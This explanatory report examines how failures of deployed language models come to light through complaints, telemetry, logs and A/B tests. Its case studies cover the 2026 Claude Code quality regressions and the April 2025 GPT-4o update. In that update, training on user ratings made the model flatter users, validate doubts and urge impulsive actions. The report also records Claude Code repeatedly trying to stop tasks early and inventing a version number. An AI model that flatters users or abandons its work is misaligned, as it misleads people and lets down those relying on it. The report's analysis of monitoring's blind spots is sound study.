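# How Failures of Deployed Language Models Become Known

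## The steps by which a failure becomes known

A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write text. People use such models as chatbots and coding assistants, and increasingly as agents, which carry out tasks with other software. The developer is the company that trains a model, and the deployer, which may be a different company, offers it to users in a product. Developers test their models before release, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that such tests cover the failures somebody anticipated, while real use produces others. Developers learn of these other failures through complaints and ratings, measurements that the product records automatically (telemetry), review of stored conversations (logs), public exposure and official reports.

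A user asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal a parking fine, and it answers 28 days when her city allows only 14. Before the developer can correct this, the user or an automatic check has to notice the error. Then a person has to report it or a program has to flag it. Someone at the developer has to pick out that report from a pile where many others are mistaken, vague or about something else. Finally, an engineer has to trace the error to its cause, which might be outdated training text, a search tool that fetched another city's rules, or a recent change to the product.

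The wrong deadline is a failure, which here means an output or action of a deployed model that is wrong, harmful or contrary to what its user or developer intended. Reliability engineers use the word more narrowly. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service, and traced it to a fault, its presumed cause. They acknowledged that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only by its consequences. Many language model failures are open to dispute, since it takes judgement to decide whether a summary missed the point or a reply was too flattering.

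If the user believes the 28 days, or doubts them and closes the window without saying so, the failure is a silent error, meaning that she gives no sign of having noticed it. Potts and Sudhof (2026) call this an "invisible failure" in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, and most of the failures in their sample were of this kind. (The older engineering term "silent failure" instead means that a system delivers nothing at all.) If she files her appeal on day 20 and loses it, the loss is a delayed harm, which is damage that appears only after the conversation that contributed to it has ended. By then she may not remember where she got the number.

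Detection lag is the time from the first occurrence of a failure to its recognition by someone able to correct it. The lag begins when the first user gets the wrong deadline, but the first complaint may come much later, so the starting date is often a guess. The European Commission's template for incident reports has fields for a start date, an end date and a detection date, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it doesn't formally define any of them.

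### Why a wrong answer sets off no alarm

In control theory, a system is observable if someone can work out its internal state from its outputs. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* describes observability in software engineering as the ability to understand a system from the outside without knowing its inner workings. A language model is harder to observe than most software because a request that produces a fluent wrong answer still succeeds on time, with no error message.

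Ordinary software has a mild form of this problem. The documentation for OpenTelemetry, a toolkit for instrumenting programs, describes a web shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always put the black shoes in the cart. A program can catch that error by comparing the order with the cart, but to catch the wrong appeal deadline it would need to have the right one.

Microsoft's incident records give some idea of how often automatic monitoring falls short. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines the company's incident tickets from June 2020 to February 2024. Microsoft's engineers follow much the same steps as above, which they call detection, triage (assigning the problem to a team), diagnosis and mitigation. One of their monitors raised an alarm when more than 4% of a service's calls failed within an hour.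 It would not detect a chatbot giving a wrong deadline, because the call itself succeeds. Among the serious incidents studied closely, 14.5% were of roughly this type: the service returned a result without errors, but the result was bad or a content filter had misjudged it.

People, whether engineers or customers, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. The gap is partly because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. The data are also almost three years old. Failures that neither a monitor nor a person noticed are missing from the figure because nobody opened a ticket for them, so it can't show how many there were.

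Noise also makes failures harder to recognize. In the same records, 11.0% of the alarms that monitors raised about AI services were false, compared with 3.8% for other services, and a more sensitive threshold would have produced more false alarms. User reports are noisy too. In early March 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began looking into reports that its coding tool had got worse. At first its staff found the reports hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and neither the company's own use of the tool nor its tests reproduced the problem.

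Three separate changes were responsible. Each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. One was a bug that made the model seem forgetful and repetitive; engineers fixed it on April 10. Another was an instruction to write less, which was added on April 16 and removed on April 20.

Tracing a failure to its cause is difficult even when the report is clear. Chen and colleagues list faulty hardware, wrong settings, defective code and misuse by the customer as possible causes of the same symptom, an unexpected output. A worn-out graphics processor, for example, can produce gibberish that looks like a fault in the model. Engineers do not always need to know the cause to stop the damage. In 15.2% of the serious incidents, they rolled back a recent change. But that only works if there was a recent change. If the model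 picked up a wrong belief in training, there is no earlier version to go back to, or none that anybody wants to use.

### The odds for a single failure

For the complaint route, the chance that one failure ends with a known cause is a product of conditional probabilities. Each factor counts only the cases that survived the step before, and the upright bar stands for "given that":

P(known cause) = P(noticed) × P(reported | noticed) × P(picked out | reported) × P(traced | picked out)

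The number of failures that remain can shrink quickly from step to step. Suppose, for illustration, that users notice 20% of failures and report 5% of those, and that the developer's staff pick out 50% of the reports and trace 90% of what they pick out. Of 1,000 failures, users would notice 200 and report 10, and staff would pick out 5 and trace an average of 4.5. Perfect tracing would add only half a failure per thousand, whereas getting users to report 10% of the failures they notice would double the number traced.

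Even if each failure has only a 4.5 in 1,000 chance of leading to a traced report, discovery can be likely when many failures share a cause. When 1,000 people get the same wrong deadline for the same reason, one traced report is enough to correct it for everybody. If the reports are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0045)^1000, or about 99%. The real chance may well be higher, since ten similar complaints are easier to notice than one.

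How often a failure occurs also determines how long it takes to detect. If it occurs 100 times a day, the developer can expect a report it can trace about every two days. If it occurs once a day, the average wait for such a report is 222 days, plus the time staff take to handle it. If a thousand different failures occur once each, no repetition makes any of them more likely to be detected, and the developer learns of only four or five.

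Heavy use also helps little when hardly anyone can notice the failure. If users notice only one failure in 100,000, as might happen with an invented detail that only a specialist would question, and the other three figures stay the same, a million identical failures have about a one in five chance of producing even one traced report. If users cannot notice the failure at all, adding more users will not produce a report.

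Using several routes at once helps less than one would expect, because different routes can miss the same failures. Suppose complaints and log review each catch half of all failures. If they missed failures independently, together they would catch 75%. But suppose half of the failures are blatant and half are subtle, and each route catches 90% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each route still catches half of all failures, but together they catch 99% of the blatant ones and 19% of the subtle ones, or 59% overall. Of 1,000 failures, they miss 410, and 405 of those are subtle.

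This second picture is more realistic. The user who trusts the 28 days does not complain. She leaves quickly, apparently satisfied, which looks good in the usage metrics. A reviewer who reads the log without the city's rules at hand sees a polite, specific, helpful reply. An automated reviewer may do no better. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that they labeled conversations with models far more capable than those that had written the replies, and that anyone who monitors the newest models in real time lacks this advantage.

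Avižienis and colleagues call it a common-mode failure when similar errors make several components fail. Different ways of detecting a failure can also fail together, so adding another helps most when it relies on something other than how the answer looks, such as the city's own count of late appeals.

### Who can see what

Sidhu and colleagues note that no single actor can see every sign of harm, and that how much each one sees depends on how people access the model.

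The table below separates four cases. In the first, the developer runs a public chatbot. In the second, an organisation's own software sends requests to the model through an API (a programming interface) for internal use. In the third, another company builds a product on the model and sells it to customers. In the fourth, people download the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run the model on their own machines.

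| | Consumer chatbot | Model reached through an API | Product built by another company | Model whose weights people download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Own conversations and what came of them | Own requests and replies, and what its software did with them | Own conversations, often without knowing which model wrote the replies | Everything, if the user also runs the model |
| Deployer | Same company as the developer | Same organisation as the user | Conversations, telemetry and complaints in its product | Whatever it chooses to log |
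| Developer | Conversations, ratings and telemetry, within privacy limits | Requests and replies, as far as contracts let it keep them; rarely the result | Traffic to the model, plus whatever the deployer passes on | Nothing automatic; only what people publish or send in |
| Outside researcher | Published statistics, public collections of conversations, own tests | Own tests | The product's behaviour from the outside | The model itself, but nobody else's conversations |
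| Authority | Mandatory reports, complaints, news | Mandatory reports, rarely anything else | Reports from whichever company the law binds, complaints, news | Reports of harm, sometimes with no clue which model was involved |

The developer sees less as the cases move from left to right. In the third case, what it sees depends on the deployer's goodwill, and in the fourth it sees almost nothing. Developers can at least make their models recognisable. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes watermark patterns inside the weights, which help investigators establish which model was involved in a harm. A watermark is useful only after someone has noticed the harm, and it sends no information back to the developer.

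*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides post-release data into three kinds: data on how a model is integrated and used, data on use within applications, and data on impacts and incidents. Developers hold most of the integration and usage data, and deployers hold most of the application data. Data on impacts and incidents is scattered among the people who suffered the consequences. Anthropic, OpenAI and some others have released anonymised usage statistics, but outsiders get little data of any of the three kinds.

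Authorities learn mainly of severe failures. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Neither law would cover a minor failure, such as one that led someone to miss a parking appeal.

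Some failures can't be detected even by reading a whole conversation. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, imagine a writing assistant used by several teams in one organisation. Each text looks fine to the team that asked for it, and only someone who compares texts across teams would notice that the assistant repeats the same narrative structure in unrelated work. In the table's terms, the deployer could discover this failure but no user could.

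### What practitioners told NIST

Rao, Keller and colleagues collected practitioners' complaints about such blind spots in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), which NIST, the US standards institute, published in March 2026. One participant in their workshops said that "open-weight models are harder to monitor and impossible to retract". They also cite literature observing that developers do not know how others use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and shares what it finds.

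The report sorts monitoring into six categories:

- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operational: does its infrastructure deliver a consistent service?
- Human factors: is the system transparent to people, and is its output of high quality?
- Security: is it safe against attacks and misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

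The wrong appeal deadline belongs under functionality or human factors. Operational monitoring, the part that most resembles older software practice, would show nothing.

To develop these categories, the team drafted a scheme from 23 papers, with some help from three language models, and held three online workshops in April and May 2025. Two small workshops, one for federal agencies and one for invited outside experts, were much like listening sessions and used six open questions. At the third and larger workshop, for NIST's AI Consortium, participants proposed their own categories and then vetted the team's draft. The report gives a total of more than 250 participants, but the attendance figures it lists for the three workshops add up to 216. The team expanded its literature review to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.

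The study's main finding is that people across the field agree on the need for monitoring, but best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology are still at an early stage. The study records what practitioners and authors said, with a June 2025 cut-off for the papers. The team did not test any monitoring method, so developers cannot use the study to learn which one works.

Its list of gaps matches the chain fairly well. For the noticing step, the reviewed papers report that correct answers to check live outputs against are often late, expensive or unavailable. For the later steps, one workshop participant found it unclear what the plan was once somebody had detected an anomaly. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject.

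## User ratings, complaints and bug reports

Users can report a failure by rating a reply, sending in a conversation, writing to customer support or posting in a public bug tracker. Deliberate signals like these are explicit feedback. Developers also infer implicit feedback from users' behaviour, such as rephrasing a question, correcting the model or leaving halfway through a task.

### What each channel sends

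A complaint is much more useful with the conversation attached. A support ticket often includes only the user's account of what went wrong, so staff have to write back for the rest. But when someone presses thumbs up or thumbs down in the Claude chat app, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, and removes the link to the user's ID before using it.

Claude Code, the company's coding tool, has several channels, which Anthropic's *Data usage* page describes:

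| Channel | What Anthropic receives |
|---|---|
| Survey during a session | The rating and nothing else |
| Request to share the transcript, after the survey | If the user agrees, the conversation with any source code in it, kept for up to six months |
| The /feedback command | The full conversation with any source code in it, kept for five years |
| Public issue on GitHub | Whatever the user writes, which anyone can read |

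The /feedback command is off by default for companies that use Claude Code through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. The survey still runs, so a bad rating may arrive with no conversation to explain it. Other users can try the steps in a public issue and add their own cases, which they can't do with private reports.

### How many users speak up

Few people press the rating buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) covers 372 programmers who used Google's internal coding assistant between March and May 2025. The programmers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and these ratings came from 2% of their conversations. The sample left out anyone who had made ten or fewer requests, so casual users may behave differently.

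Complaints inside the conversation are somewhat more common. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, just under 4% of which contain feedback. Much of that feedback, such as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural", would not help an engineer.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got a far higher figure by reading conversations themselves. In 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, 30 of the users' second messages contained feedback. Part of the gap comes from how feedback is defined, so a feedback rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted. For example, they counted a request to label a chart's y-axis because it implies that the first chart fell short.

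People who readily correct their colleagues give chatbots much less feedback. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users and identified four barriers to good feedback: common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Verifiability matters most for detecting failures, because users who cannot check an answer cannot tell whether there is an error to report. Nam and colleagues attribute the scarcity of ratings to people not wanting to interrupt their work.

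The ratings that users do submit tend to be generous. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) found that users were much more lenient when they gave a score than when they answered an interviewer's questions, and that their scores correlated only weakly with their answers. The people who give feedback are also not a random sample of users. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised replies were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praise a model for complying with requests it should have refused. Some people also prefer flattering answers to accurate ones, which is a bigger problem when a developer trains on ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

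### Reading dissatisfaction from behaviour

Because ratings are so scarce, developers look for other signs of dissatisfaction. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for improving agents, lists rephrasing, repeated questions, frustrated language and abrupt changes of topic. The system multiplies each sign's weight (0.5 or 0.8 for implicit signs) by its confidence that the sign is present, and sends a session to diagnosis if the highest product is at least 0.7. Signs with a weight of 0.5 therefore can't trigger a diagnosis, however many appear. The system treats an abrupt end to a session as explicit, high-confidence evidence of dissatisfaction, which seems too strong, since people also leave when they have what they wanted.

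Claude Code's leaked source code contained a much cruder detector, a word filter that flagged frustrated prompts. A developer told Scientific American that such a filter costs nothing to run, whereas checking every prompt with a language model would be expensive at Claude Code's scale.

Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the tone of every prompt after the first. It labelled about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive, together more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating. The labels matched those of human readers in 75% of cases overall and in 85% of the negative ones. But the readers were also judging tone, so their agreement doesn't show whether the labels reflect the correctness of the answers. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand or pleased with a subtly wrong one.

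A stricter test uses labels from the users themselves. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, took 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them, and tried to detect the dissatisfaction from each user's next message. They scored each method by, roughly, its precision (the share of its flags that are real cases) averaged over all levels of recall (the share of real cases that it flags). Random flagging would score 17.8%, the share of messages that followed a dissatisfying reply. GPT-5.1, without special training for the task, scored about 26%. The best method scored about 33%, so roughly two in three of its flags would be false.

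Some methods did better when they were also given the user's previous message. One that looks for unusual messages went from 20.0% to 32.8%. In one conversation, a user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and then wrote only "SHORTER". The second message reveals little on its own, but the change in manner is easy to see when it is compared with the first.

Detectors also miss a lot of feedback. Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in full conversations, and it found 35.9% of the cases, with a precision of 61.1%. A current model would probably do better, but it is hard to say how much, because dissatisfied users often write nothing that shows their dissatisfaction.

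Users' written complaints can contain information that a model would not find alone. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise 1,000 replies that real users had criticised. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 70% of the problems without seeing the complaint and 89% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 26% without it and 53% with it.

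Another language model judged what counted as fixed, and it agreed only weakly with a human check on these conversations (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A parallel experiment, in which the researchers planted errors and simulated the complaints, gives firmer evidence. The kappa there was 0.81, and complaints raised the larger model's fix rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller one's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

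Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter classified only 47.9% of the real feedback as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest was personal, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. The researchers also examined cases where a revision made using the complaint fixed the problem but one made without it did not. On the real conversations, an automated judge preferred the fixed reply in only 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller, so a developer who relied on that judge would often discard the fix.

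### Why a real fault hides in the daily total

Suppose a product has 1,000,000 sessions a day and users complain about 0.5% of them, or 5,000. A new fault then affects 1% of sessions, or 10,000, and users complain about 5% of those. The affected sessions now produce 500 complaints instead of the usual 50, which raises the daily total from 5,000 to 5,450.

If complaints arrived independently at a constant rate, the total would have a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.995), or about 71. A rise of 450 is more than six times that, too large to attribute to chance. But real totals also vary with the day of the week, outages, price changes and popular posts on Reddit. If a daily swing of 10%, or 500 complaints, is normal, a total of 5,450 would not stand out.

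A lasting rise is easier to detect over several days. If the daily total has a standard deviation of 500 and the days are independent, the average over 16 days has a standard deviation of 500/√16 = 125, so a lasting rise of 450 stands out. By then the fault is more than two weeks old, and the wait may well be longer because real swings tend to last several days.

Sorting the complaints into groups can help more. Suppose the fault affects only sessions that users resume after a break, which make up 2% of the total, and raises complaints about them from 100 a day to 550. The increase is obvious to anyone who counts those complaints separately, but someone has to think of doing that. There are also hundreds of possible ways to divide the complaints, so on any given day the count in a few groups will jump by chance.

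### The Claude Code complaints of March and April 2026

One of the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 was a fault in resumed sessions. (Anthropic had already had trouble tracing complaints to a set of infrastructure bugs in 2025.) Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which came out on April 23, gives the dates:

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
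|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how much the model reasons before it acts | March 4 to April 7 | The tool seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool, usage limits that ran out early |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code |

The lower default and the bug overlapped for twelve days. Between April 10 and April 16, none of the three was in effect. Complaints made on March 10 and April 18 were therefore about different faults, and someone who tried the latest version on April 12 might have found nothing wrong.

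Anthropic lowered the default effort deliberately, because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and in internal tests medium effort did only slightly worse. A dialog told users about the change. When they complained, Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium. After more complaints, the company reversed the change. A search for bugs would not have found this problem, because the software was working as intended.

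The bug affected sessions idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, when the user came back, so that resuming would take less computation. Instead it deleted reasoning on every later turn, leaving the model with less and less record of why it had made its choices. Anthropic believes the bug also explains separate complaints about usage limits, because the deletions forced the system to reprocess text that would otherwise have been in its cache.

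Human and automated code reviews had missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other, a change in how the tool displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Some heavy users normally work in resumed sessions, which Anthropic called a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, reports having 11 such sessions open at once and estimates spending more time in them than in new ones.

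The instruction to write less set a limit of 25 words for text between actions and 100 words for most final replies. It had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests while removing lines of the model's standing instructions to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the models then in use.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a model's pass rate falls from 80% to 77%. If each version is tested on its own random set of tasks, about 1,500 tasks per version are needed for the difference to be twice its standard error. Testing both versions on the same tasks usually requires fewer, but still far more than one programmer would try before complaining.

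### A user with better records

The most detailed complaint, an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, appeared on GitHub in early April. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified the account that posted it as Stella Laurenzo's. Another GitHub user, benvanik (2026), posted the full text in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, with a note that Claude had produced the text from benvanik's own data.

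The logs cover January 30 to April 1. Claude read 6.6 files for every one it edited in the first two weeks, but only 2.0 between March 8 and 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The user interrupted the model 0.9 times per 1,000 actions at the start and 11.4 times by the end of March. Signs of frustration appeared in 9.8% of prompts after March 8, up from 5.8%.

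Few others could have made this comparison, because Claude Code deletes session files from the user's machine after 30 days by default, and Anthropic normally keeps business customers' data for 30 days too. In a Hacker News discussion of the GitHub issue, the audit's author wrote that anyone without backups "has only memories to go off of".

The audit measured the decline better than it explained it. It attributed the decline to shallower reasoning, which it linked to an update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, who posts as bcherny, replied that the update changed only the display, and that the gaps it left in local files had probably skewed the analysis. Reads per edit had also fallen sharply by mid-February, before any of the three changes. Cherny mentioned an earlier change, which had let the model set the length of its reasoning since February 9.

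The user's own work had also changed, from at most three sessions at a time in February to as many as ten or more in March. One of the audit's most striking figures is that a script caught Claude trying to stop early 173 times after March 8 and never before, but the zero is a weak baseline because the user wrote the script in response to that behaviour. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reasonably concludes that the symptoms in the audit closely match the three causes, although Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim.

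Complete transcripts sped up the discussion. Cherny asked for the ID numbers of bug reports to find out whether there was a fault or the results were "within variance". One user sent five. Claude had not reasoned at all in the turns where it made something up, such as a version number, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested a setting that forces a fixed amount of reasoning. One person wrote that it made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the transcripts still got poor results. The lack of reasoning in some turns, a possible cause, is not among the three causes in Anthropic's later account.

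By then many users thought that the company had dismissed them. Commenters in the thread objected that Anthropic had closed the GitHub issue that contained the audit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported that the company had at first implied that users were largely to blame, that some felt "gaslit" and that several had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic rejected the charge that it lacked transparency. LeadDev noted that Anthropic's full explanation came about seven weeks after the first change. In it, Anthropic credited the diagnosis to users who had sent /feedback reports or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

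### Which faults complaints bring out

Claude Code was close to the best case for detecting failures through complaints. The tool got worse suddenly, so regular users could compare it with what they remembered. The same faults kept recurring, and programmers could run the code and see it fail. Even so, the lower default lasted 34 days and the bug lasted 15.

When a fault has existed since release, users have no better version to compare with. Someone who asks a chatbot once about a parking appeal has none either, and is rarely an expert on parking law. A one-off error may draw a single complaint that staff reasonably set aside as noise. In automated work, there may be no user watching at all. A Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ warned that drops in quality there are "silent until 3 tasks downstream".

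## Usage metrics and A/B tests

Telemetry does not require users to report anything, so it also covers automated work that nobody is watching. For each request, the software around a language model can record how long the reply took, how much text went in and out, which version of the model answered and whether the request ended in an error. For an agent, it can also record every tool call (a request from the model to other software, such as a search engine) and whether the call succeeded. Combined over days or weeks, these records show how long sessions last, how often people retry and how many come back.

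Some failures are easy to see in these records. In an outage, requests fail or stop arriving. When servers are overloaded, response times rise. If an application needs replies in a fixed format, its software rejects malformed ones, and engineers can count the rejections. A tool whose interface has changed returns error codes. Engineers can set alarms on these measurements and often learn of a problem before anyone complains.

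A wrong answer in the correct format, such as the 28-day appeal deadline, doesn't change any of these measurements. It passes the format check, and if the model looked up another city's rules, the tool call still succeeded.

Usage figures are a closer measure of what people think of the product, but they are ambiguous. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, report that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. An OpenAI spokesperson told them that returning users show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". People may also come back because it flatters them, or because they never found out that its last answer was wrong.

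### From candidate to release

Telemetry is more useful when a developer uses it to compare two versions of a model. In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to more and more people while it is still easy to withdraw. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company did this in spring 2025.

Staff first ran the candidate on fixed sets of test questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. This is called offline evaluation because no live users take part. In-house experts then talked to the model at length to get a feel for how it behaved in practice, which the company calls a "vibe check". The company also ran safety evaluations, mostly for harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, and these could block a launch. Tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception mainly served to track progress.

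OpenAI ran an A/B test on each candidate that passed the earlier checks, giving the new version to a small number of users while the rest kept the old one. Because users are assigned at random, a holiday or an outage affects both groups alike, which removes much of the noise that can hide a fault in a daily complaint total. OpenAI compared thumbs ratings, users' choices between two replies shown side by side, and usage patterns.

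If the results are good, the developer rolls the version out gradually, perhaps to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, while monitoring telemetry and complaints. If something goes wrong, the developer rolls back by sending traffic to the previous version. A gradual rollout limits the damage only if each stage lasts longer than the fault takes to become noticeable.

### How many users a test needs

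Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) give a common rule of thumb for the number of users in each arm, or group, of an A/B test: n ≈ 16σ²/δ², where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the smallest difference the test should detect. The 16 is the approximate value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². By convention, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

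For an outcome that each user either has or does not have, with probability p, the variance σ² is p(1 − p). With d for the difference, the rule becomes:

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

Suppose that 0.10% of users suffer some harmful outcome with the old version and 0.12% with the new one. The average rate is 0.11%, so p = 0.0011, and d = 0.0002:

n = 16 × 0.0011 × 0.9989 / 0.0002² ≈ 440,000

The test needs about 440,000 users per arm, or 880,000 in all. On average, 440 people in the first arm and 528 in the second would suffer the harm. The difference of 88 is about 2.8 times its standard deviation. Even with this many users, the test would fail to detect the rise one time in five.

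ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so two such arms would have included less than 0.2% of them. Most companies that build products on a model have far fewer users. With 10,000 users per arm, the rate would have to rise from 0.10% to about 0.27% for the test to have the same chance of detecting the increase.

Rarer outcomes require even more users to detect. A rise from 0.010% to 0.012% is the same 20% relative increase as a rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, but detecting it takes ten times as many users, about 4.4 million per arm. Measurement errors also increase the number of users needed. If a classifier detects every user who suffers the harm but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, false flags far outnumber real ones, and detecting the rise from 0.10% to 0.12% takes about 4.5 million users per arm.

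Checking more outcomes produces more false alarms. If staff check 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level and the new version is no different from the old, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. A stricter threshold lowers this chance, but the test then needs more users.

A developer with enough users can overcome all of these difficulties, but more users do not help when the metric does not measure the property that has failed. If an update doubles the number of invented legal deadlines, but users rate a confident wrong deadline as highly as a correct one, the expected difference in ratings is zero, and a test on a hundred million people would only confirm that more precisely. If users prefer the faulty version, a bigger test is harmful because it makes the developer more certain that the update is an improvement.

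### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The problem arose in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes the kinds of reply that score well more likely. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes reward agreement. Other changes involved fresher data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal,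 which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Engineers made many candidate versions, and the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety went to A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

The A/B test was a poor check on this kind of training because both relied on users' approval. Training had pushed the model towards replies that earn a thumbs-up, and the test then counted thumbs-up ratings. The side-by-side choices were not independent evidence either. People involved in training GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal, in a report that To Vima carried, that researchers had used millions of such choices to train updates to the model.

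In the vibe check, which was hands-on testing, some testers felt the model was "slightly off". Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that no tester had explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. A member of that team said HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated the user too much.

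OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, although its written guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The testers therefore had no score to support their feeling about the model, and managers went with the favourable A/B results.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | The rollout begins |
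| Friday, April 25 | The rollout is complete, and chief executive Sam Altman announces that the update has improved the model's personality |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26 and 27 | Staff monitor usage and feedback while complaints spread online |
| Late on Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the flattery |
| Monday, April 28 | A full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |

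The rollout took about a day, so everyone had the update before the weekend of monitoring began. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people to the update, but fewer people would have been able to report problems with it.

Users' public posts did much to expose the fault. Know Your Meme's *GPT-4o Glazing Users* records that jokes about "glazing", slang for excessive flattery, spread soon after the release, and that Altman responded, "yeah it glazes too much, will fix". One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the reply that it had potential. Anybody could try a similar question and post the result. OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up", but neither of its accounts of the episode separates the effect of the posts from that of private feedback and usage data, so it is unclear whether the company would have acted by Sunday without the posts.

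The same model won its A/B test and then drew a lot of scorn. One explanation, from a comment quoted in Fortune, is that flattering answers probably win a side-by-side comparison but become unbearable when they are everywhere. Another is that A/B tests measure averages. If an update makes 10% of users a little more likely to return and infuriates 1%, the average may well improve, but the infuriated users will be the ones who post about it.

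### A quick recovery from a conspicuous fault

OpenAI recognised the fault about three days after the rollout began and had reversed the update by about the fifth day. Claude Code's lower default effort, by comparison, lasted 34 days. On this reading the release process worked reasonably well: tests cannot anticipate everything, and monitoring and rollback are there for the rest. (The lag is somewhat longer if it starts with the A/B test, whose users met the flattery first.)

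A less comforting interpretation is that the update had passed every formal check and people caught it because its behavior was absurd. It is easy to see that something is wrong when a model praises a soggy cereal cafe. If the update had made the model only slightly more agreeable, it would have had the same good A/B results, but people would have been less likely to notice the problem.

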